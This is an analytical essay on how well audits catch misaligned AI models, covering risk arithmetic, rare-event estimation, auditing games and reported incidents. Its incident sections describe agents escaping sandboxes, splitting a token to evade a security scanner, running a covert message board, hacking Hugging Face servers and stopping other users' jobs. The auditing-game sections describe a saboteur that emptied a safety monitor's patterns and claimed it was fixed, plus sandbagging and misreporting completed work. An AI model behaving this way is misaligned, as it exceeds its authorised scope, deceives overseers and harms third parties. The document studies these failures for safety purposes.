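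The developer usually won't know whether its training attempts are independent or share a cause of misalignment, but the second audit gives some evidence. After one flag, the chance of another is 12.5% if the attempts are independent and 53% if they share a cause. Two flags in a row are therefore a good reason to stop retraining and look for the cause.

Real attempts probably lie somewhere between the two cases. If a developer keeps the same pretrained model and repeats only the last stage of training, a flaw from an earlier stage would survive. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that internally deployed models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors. If one of these models were sabotaging that work, every attempt might suffer. The arithmetic also assumes that the developer uses the audit only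 to accept or reject finished models. If the developer trains a model on the audit's results, the model may learn to pass while remaining misaligned, and even the 2.3% is then too low.

Developers retrain models after bad findings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment where it ran. It then posted results on a public website, though it had been told to post them only to the company's Slack. In another case, the model split a login token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise the token. OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed such behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that could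 stop a session.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is good evidence about the failures OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence about what made the model so willing to work around restrictions, because OpenAI retrained the same model and built the tests from its known mistakes.

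### Harm before the release audit

Suppose that two of the five percentage points of h arise during training and internal deployment, before a release audit can prevent anything. Then even if the developer acts effectively on every true flag, the risk is 0.26% instead of 0.1%:

10% × (2% + 20% × 3%) = 0.26%

If it acts on half, the risk is 0.38%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. An audit done only before release, however thorough, would not have covered that model.

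On May 12, during training, a sandboxed agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service the agents used to install software. Agents that were supposed to work separately turned it into a message board, and on May 26 one of them used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

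By July 4 the agents' traffic had knocked out the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents had a new message board by July 8. Many of them were stuck on test problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and they went looking for answers elsewhere. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 production servers. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, after another alert.

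OpenAI therefore had accurate warnings more than six weeks before the break-in but did not act on them effectively. The leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. A more sensitive detector would not necessarily have helped, because the existing findings had not reached the right people or had not led them to stop.

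People and security tools raised the flags based on what the agents did, and OpenAI later reviewed the agents' actions, outputs and written reasoning. The company says its current monitor of written reasoning, which it was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on June 27.

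OpenAI has since changed its default response to the most severe alerts, so responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responses can still take hours, however. In another incident on September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

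Anthropic tried to audit Mythos Preview earlier by holding a 24-hour review before internal use. During the review, it kept the model out of its agentic tools and gave only a small group access. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Most were behavioural. For example, the team replayed a week of real coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Interpretability had a supporting role in one assessment, in which the team repeated the automated behavioural audit while using steering to suppress evaluation awareness.

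The team found no evidence of pervasive misalignment and recommended going ahead. They also found that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, and that it was better than its predecessor at finishing covert side tasks without a monitor noticing. But the most worrying behaviours did not appear during the window, only during monitored internal use. In one later incident, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally.

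Several features of the exercise made such a miss likely. The automated auditor had trouble simulating the long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred, and rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find. Restricting access to a small group made the test safer but excluded much of the variety of ordinary use. The short deadline also encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the testing window worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

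The running example supports that judgement. Suppose a hurried check before internal use catches 30% of misaligned models, all of which the later audit would also have caught, and the developer acts on every true flag. The risk falls from 0.26% to 0.2%. But if staff supervise models less closely after they pass the check, the misaligned ones among them may become more likely to cause early harm, and an increase of about 43% in that chance cancels the gain.

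By September, OpenAI had also added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. The agents' message board began during training, before the point at which this evaluation takes place. OpenAI now also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during any training in which they use tools.

The law adds little pressure to act early. Transformer reports that California's SB 53, in force in 2026, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use but sets no minimum standard for managing it.

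### Do findings change decisions?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe.

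These are behavioural findings, and OpenAI has not said that interpretability played any part in the decision. The alignment headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the preceding model, also list behavioural tests, such as respecting warnings and declining to exploit a planted target. A separate chapter covers how well monitors can follow the model's behaviour. The decision shows that behavioural evidence can stop a planned launch at a leading developer, but it remains untested whether a suspicious probe score could do the same.

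The shelving also shows that one good score may not settle much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the next version, GPT-6.1, did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within scope.

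OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's system card, quoted at length in TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports alignment scores mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI may well have fixed the worst of the problem, but an outsider would see the same two months of work and passing test results if the cause remained.

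The AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that evidence from a model's internals alone will often lead to costly action. Its post *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes a hypothetical tool that reads a model's internals and predicts that a proposed action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. Experts study the action and cannot see how it would cause harm, even after hearing an explanation. The post argues that even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support, its warning would not convince enough of the relevant people to take drastic action.

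If this is right, e is lower for interpretability findings than for behavioural ones. Suppose that of the 80 misaligned models the audit flags, behavioural tests catch 60 and interpretability alone catches the other 20. If the developer acts effectively on 36 of the first group and 4 of the second, it still acts effectively on half of the true flags. But interpretability alone accounts for a quarter of the detected misalignment and only a tenth of the reduction in risk (0.02 of 0.2 percentage points).

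Internal evidence of misalignment can be useful even when it does not persuade everyone. It can direct auditors to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, although Redwood Research warns that a sufficiently determined search might make any model look misaligned. It can also help show whether apparent sabotage was deliberate. Staff who believe the evidence can take smaller precautions, such as closer monitoring, without having to persuade everyone else. The most relevant proposal here is to have a detector trigger a commitment the developer has already made. Agreeing in advance on what to do when the detector flags a model would avoid some of the argument at that point, provided that someone enforces the agreement.

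Anthropic's earlier safety policy made one such commitment, promising to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy took effect on February 24, the same day that Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to internal use.

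The argument for the change is that less careful rivals may overtake a developer that pauses alone. But under the change, a worrying audit is least likely to stop development when the race is close, which is also when the temptation to explain the result away is strongest. Anthropic can still choose to hold a model back, as it did when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. However, it based that decision largely on the model's cyberattack capabilities and stated that its policy had not required it, so the decision is little evidence of what Anthropic would do after an audit found misalignment.

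### Rival developers

One developer's audit can remove only that developer's share of the total risk. If five developers each have an independent 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 2.5%. If one of them adopts the audit and acts on half of the true flags, its own risk falls by 40%, to 0.3%, but the total falls only to about 2.3%.

Rivals can also release their own models in place of withheld ones. Suppose the developer withholds every flagged model and a rival releases an unaudited model in place of each. If the rival's model carries the usual 0.5% risk, the risk from whichever model is released rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, so most of the benefit remains. But if the misalignment comes from training methods that both companies use, the replacement is misaligned whenever the withheld model was. The risk then returns to 0.5%, as it does when one developer retrains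 without removing a shared cause.

Competition makes it hard for a developer to pause for long. In August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, Bloomberg reported, and advertised a better score than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face incident soon.

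A finding can also help other companies. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing before deployment, according to Axios. If one developer published its finding and that led the other four in the example to halve their risks, the total would fall to about 1.3%. That is a much larger reduction than the developer could achieve by acting on every true flag but keeping the finding to itself.

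## Can the chance of a rare catastrophic action be estimated from a model's internals?

A model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave at a rate too low for the tests to reveal. If r is the chance that it misbehaves in a single use, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so after n clean trials an auditor can be 95% confident that r is below about 3/n.

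With 2,100 clean transcripts, about as many as one audit in *How often do audits catch models trained to be misaligned?* produced, the bound is 0.14%, which still allows about 140,000 bad events in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one event in 100 million uses would take 300 million clean transcripts.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Auditors look for provocative situations, so misbehaviour may be more common in their transcripts than in ordinary work, and the true rate may be well below the bound. But if real users create a situation that the auditors never tried, the transcripts put no bound on how often the model misbehaves in it. Trials that are minor variations on a few scenarios also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

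Very low rates of harmful output matter because people use these models so much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and so produces one harmful output a day on average. They also found that checking only one answer per query can miss harmful outputs. The open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its likeliest answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

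### Calculating a rate without finding an example

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from September 2024, proposes calculating the rate from the network itself. The auditor first needs a catastrophe detector C, a program that returns 1 if the model's output would lead to large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. The auditor also chooses a distribution D of inputs, broad enough to give dangerous inputs at least some tiny probability. If M is the model, the goal is to estimate

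P(C(M(x)) = 1), for an input x drawn from D

If the detector is also a neural network, attaching it to the end of the model makes one larger network whose only output is 0 or 1.

The auditor then works through this network one layer at a time, describing the distribution of activations that inputs from D would produce at each layer. In the simplest version, this description is a multidimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, defined by the averages of the activations and how they vary together. The auditor uses one layer's description and the network's weights to calculate the best-fitting description for the next layer. The estimate is the probability that the final description assigns to an output of 1.

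The chance of a catastrophic action can be estimated without finding an input that causes one, because the internal features that combine to produce it can each be fairly common. Suppose a detector returns 1 only when an output is extreme in 20 particular ways at once, and the internal feature behind each of these is active on one input in 100. A few thousand samples are enough to measure each frequency. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if the 20 features always occur together, the true probability is 1%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

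The Alignment Research Center argues that even rough estimates of the chance of catastrophic action could expose a scheming model. Even a very careful one would probably mistake a few tests for real use and act catastrophically in them. An aligned model would almost never produce something as complex as a catastrophic plan by accident, so the estimate would only have to distinguish between two very different rates of catastrophic action.

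The group also considers its layer-by-layer scheme fundamentally flawed and offers it mainly as a simple illustration. In one counterexample, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the output is always 1. But if the scheme's calculation is too coarse to follow the function, it treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability that the output is 1.

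### Experiments on small networks

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran early experiments on transformers with one, two and four layers. They studied a harmless rare event, in which the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. Inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution through each model. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

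Two of the methods used importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the target and then gives each success less weight to correct for the biased sampling. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations or output scores. The better extrapolation method split each recorded activation into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, tens of thousands of real activations yield billions of realistic synthetic ones.

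Both importance-sampling methods, which look for inputs that produce the rare output, beat both extrapolation methods, which estimate its probability without finding any. All four beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't rely on finding examples, because finding one can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled code that nobody can reverse), an auditor can't find an input that gives a chosen hash but can estimate that hash's probability well by treating the hashes as random.

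Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models with a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, their algorithm keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them, and varies the copies in ways meant to keep them realistic.

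The new estimates centred closer to the true values than those from recombined activations, which tended to be too high, but they were also more scattered. The methods that searched for inputs often found none for the rarest targets and gave an estimate of zero. The new method did better than recombination, or about as well, when over- and underestimates were penalised equally, but recombination did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. An auditor of catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer recombination because it tends to overestimate.

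All such extrapolation depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose a detector fires when a score is five standard deviations above average. If the scores follow a Gaussian, this happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. Under a heavier-tailed distribution with the same average and standard deviation (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), it happens about once in 1,500. Even with the heavier tail, a sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 50% chance of containing no such score, so it may not be enough to tell which distribution is right. Parulekar and Liu got much better results with a heavy-tailed assumption than with a Gaussian, but traced some of their remaining underestimates to tails that still did not fit the assumed distribution.

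The Alignment Research Center has since estimated the probability of rare events without running any samples through the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm tracks the averages and correlations of the activations from layer to layer, along with a measure of how far their distribution departs from a Gaussian. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events.

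However, these networks were untrained, and the calculation depends on their weights being random. Training selects weights for the behavior they produce, which creates structure that the algorithm does not account for. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem and suspect that solving it will require information about how training produced the weights.

### Forecasts from the extremes of a sample

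Researchers have made more progress on full-size chat models with behavioural evidence from the models' outputs. Two queries can both get safe answers in a test and still carry very different risks, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

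Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers found that for large n it often follows

−log Q(n) ≈ A × n⁻ᵏ

The method fits the constants A and k to the ten riskiest queries in a test set, then extrapolates to larger numbers of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, with a tenfold increase in queries. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from a test that produced no harmful output.

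In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a test closer to misalignment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does with real tools.

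Estimating the probability of eliciting a rare harmful answer takes many samples, and interpretability can reduce that number. Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations so that it misbehaves often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. This gives an estimate of how often the original model would produce harmful answers, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

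The steering only makes harmful answers easier to find, since another AI model reads the text and decides whether it is harmful. The steered model also has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original. A direction that makes a model comply with harmful requests might not elicit a plan to sabotage its developer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the unaltered model, repeatedly shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

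### Obstacles to a usable estimate

Nobody yet knows how to build the detector. The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each proposed action, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. Even if the weaker model catches only a small share of catastrophic actions, the estimate could still distinguish scheming models from sound ones. But a scheming model that has identified a harmful action the detector can never recognise can take that action while the estimated rate stays near zero. False alarms are also a problem, because harmless but odd outputs could trigger the detector more often than a scheming model makes a mistake.

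Real inputs will also differ from those in D, sometimes in ways that look trivial. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request and 0.15%, about 300 million times higher, for the riskiest of its 25 rewordings. The lower figure is uncertain because the researchers checked their method against only 10,000 direct samples per request. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts account for a larger number of queries but not for new kinds of queries.

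Scaling up is another difficulty. Parulekar and Liu tested their method on networks of at most four layers and on single tokens, but a catastrophic action by an AI agent could involve thousands of tokens and many exchanges with other software. They also warn that the extreme activations their algorithm finds may not correspond to any real text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which offers a general framework for such work, describes the field as "still in its infancy".

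The risk is even harder to estimate for a model that waits for a signal, an extreme case of context-dependent misalignment. Such a model might behave safely until its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve after release. If D assigns this signal zero probability, a perfect estimate for D can be zero even when the danger in real use is high. Broadening D to cover every possible text hardly helps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random text would match a particular 20-token signal about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, which is unrelated to how likely the signal is in real use. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build estimates that use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but it does not yet have a method.

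### From a rate to a risk

A pass or a flag changes only the probability that a model is misaligned. A tail estimate would give the chance of a harmful attempt more directly. If the rate is r per use and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in N uses is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With a rate of one in a billion and 100 million uses, the chance of at least one catastrophic action is 9.5%. If the developer allows only 10 million uses, it falls to 1%, so the estimate can help the developer decide how widely to release the model. Errors in the rate matter just as much. If the true rate is ten times higher than estimated, the chance over 100 million uses is 63%. If the auditor has only the 0.14% upper bound from 2,100 clean transcripts, the chance could be as high as practically 100%.

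The independence assumption may fail here too, because copies of a scheming model could all wait for the same signal. An attempt in any given period would then be less likely than the formula implies, but if the signal came, many copies might act at once.

The auditor also has to allow for the chance that the estimate does not apply. In the invented example that opened this discussion of risk, the model had a 2% chance (10% × 20%) of attempting serious harm. Suppose a tail estimate puts the chance of an attempt at only 0.01%, but there is a 20% chance that the estimate misses the relevant danger, in which case the 2% stands. The overall chance is then

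0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 0.41%

The estimated chance of a catastrophic action can't fall below 0.4% here, however small the tail estimate is, because the method itself may be wrong. The possibility that an audit tool may miss a problem sets a minimum in the same way.

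## How often do audits catch models trained to be misaligned?

The 80% sensitivity in the running example is invented. Real figures come from auditing games, in which one group of researchers makes models misaligned on purpose and another group tries to find the misalignment without knowing what the first group did. Because the first group knows the right answers, it can score the audit, which nobody can do with a released model. Results so far range from auditors catching every misaligned model to auditors missing the only one in the game, and they depend heavily on how hard the first group tried to hide the misalignment.

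### A hidden objective

Anthropic published its first auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden reward-hacking objective, then trained it to conceal the objective from people who tried to draw it out. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. Anthropic describes this as the only one of its major exercises in which the researchers worked extensively to make the misaligned trait hard to discover.

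All four teams examined the same model, so "three of four" is the share of teams that succeeded, not the share of misaligned models a good team would catch. The game also included no aligned models, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game using conversation, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed that it did. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Many attempts failed because the agent fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings,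 the success rate rose to 42%.

That is a smaller improvement than it may seem, because four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. With many agents running, at least one probably found the right answer more often than the combined process recognised it.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks through training data for passages by meaning, were key to winning the game. This is the best result for interpretability in any of these games, but it comes from one model, and the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent. Interpretability was also only partly responsible for the result, because semantic search uses training data rather than activations, and an outside auditor may not be allowed to see that data.

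### Behavioural audits of prompted quirks, emergent misalignment and sabotage

Anthropic built another, purely behavioural agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model and reports anything worrying. The researchers tested it on versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose system prompts told them to display ten quirks, and it found seven. These models were following instructions and had not been trained to be misaligned.

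Anthropic later said the agent achieved this result with no human participation, though according to the original account, a person must review the many potentially concerning transcripts it produces. One of the three quirks the agent missed, a form of passive sandbagging on research, matters for catastrophic risk. This deliberate underperformance is easy to mistake for ordinary weakness at the task.

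Finding a problem is easier when the auditor knows what to look for. A companion agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

The same automated behavioural audit also tested four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with a more realistic kind of misalignment. Anthropic made them using variants of its production training to study emergent misalignment, in which training that encourages a narrow fault leads to different and possibly worse misbehaviour elsewhere. The audit scored all four as less well aligned than matching baseline models. If the scores were unrelated to alignment, this would happen one time in 16.

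Researchers then read through the results, with much less time than a real audit would allow, and in all four misaligned models found deception that would have triggered a major investigation in production. But they also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four baselines, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them. A rule of flagging every model with concerning behaviour would therefore have flagged all eight models, giving the flag a likelihood ratio of 1. The audit ranked the models correctly, but an auditor with a single new model has to decide how much concerning behaviour is too much.

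The clearest success came in January 2026, when Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal systems. They instructed it to sabotage the company's work, recorded what it did, deleted the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained new models on what remained. They trained one saboteur on blatant damage, such as deleting test files, and two on subtler flaws in code and advice. One of those two also trained on invented documents explaining why Claude had turned against Anthropic. The researchers also included two models that were not saboteurs.

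An automated agent tested the models with about 700 different starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to classify the models, and got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model. Coin flips would get all five right 3% of the time.

In this behavioural audit, the auditor and the agent judged the models by their actions, answers and written reasoning, without using activations. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It rewrote the functions that load deception and self-preservation patterns so that they returned empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

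On its own, the agent found only the blatant saboteur. It nearly always noticed sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but it left out this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other erratic misbehaviour. Average scores also did not distinguish the two subtler saboteurs from the sound models. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself, including those marked as bizarre.

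The game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because both sound models used for comparison misbehaved more than Anthropic's production models do. If the agent had compared the three saboteurs with production Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have exposed them all by their scores alone. The game was easy in other respects. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and some of them stated their goal in their written reasoning. The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to see sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model would be much harder to catch if it only made what look like honest mistakes.

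### The exercise that Anthropic's audit failed

In its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that its audit had missed a model organism the company had trained to evade audits in a specific way. The model's harmful behaviour appeared only under conditions of use that the audit did not reproduce. The model had not been trained to disguise this behaviour or to avoid mentioning it in other contexts. Anthropic calls the exercise an alignment audit and does not separate the contributions of behavioural tests and interpretability, so the miss counts against the process as a whole.

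Anthropic considered the failure limited for two reasons. Its staff were not using models under the conditions that brought out the behaviour, so the same flaw in a real model would have done no harm. Its monitoring also detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and the tools that monitor training detected the data used to instil it.

These are reasons to expect less harm when an audit misses a misaligned model. In the earlier formula for the risk of catastrophe, they lower h, the chance that a misaligned model causes harm, but don't change s, the audit's sensitivity. The point about staff usage could also stop holding, since Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool or a different way of running the model could create the missing conditions.

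Anthropic adds that auditing had detected misaligned models in all its earlier exercises. That is true of each exercise as a whole, but in one of them the agent missed three of ten quirks.

### Interpretability against behavioural tools

Most of these games use too few models to compare tools. *AuditBench*, from February 2026, has 56 models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are visible in many ordinary conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts.

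The researchers instilled each behaviour by training models on either example conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trains the model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one, called KTO, also penalises confessions. Fourteen behaviours and four combinations of training methods give the 56 models.

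An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It repeated this 16 times for every model and set-up.

Three of the behavioural tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling has it write the user's next message. Text completion has it continue a text outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, another model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results to the agent. Another behavioural tool provides summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor.

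The five interpretability tools are sparse autoencoders, two types of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words, as though they came from the last layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Set-up | Evidence | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Behavioural | 58.0% |
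| Scaffolded user sampling | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Behavioural | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Interpretability | 22.3% |

The best behavioural tools beat every interpretability tool, even on the models where interpretability did best. Those models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and they account for the 6.7-point gain over chat alone described earlier. Interpretability made almost no difference on the models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and it lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups with the stronger training. The groups are equal in size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Steering towards honesty caused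 much of the loss, and the other four interpretability tools averaged between 38% and 39% success over all the models.

An extra tool can make an audit worse because the agent has limited time and attention. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads instead of asking more useful questions. At other times the agent failed to use good evidence from a tool. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

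Scaffolding helped because the agent didn't need to be good at using a tool. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had plain text completion, it never tried it. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much work the researchers put into packaging each tool, although they also heavily filtered the output of the interpretability tools. A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might get more from both kinds of tool.

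Average success rates hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8 by showing features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about specific policies. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the scaffolded behavioural tools each raised it to 15. No interpretability tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling made the model write messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

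The hardest models were trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that tested its tools only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate the tools' effectiveness.

The way researchers build a model organism can make it easier or harder for interpretability tools to analyse. Training on documents can leave traces in the activations that simple tools can read, so part of the 6.7-point gain may reflect those traces. Training can also damage a model in ways that make these tools less effective. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 small models that each followed a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The original models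 had learned to answer in a single word and had lost much of their ordinary conversational ability. After gentler retraining, the logit lens's ability to identify the rule improved most in the models that had regained the most general ability.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which were trained by different methods to have harmless quirks. The logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations in small models, but they suggest that an interpretability tool sometimes scores poorly because the test model is damaged.

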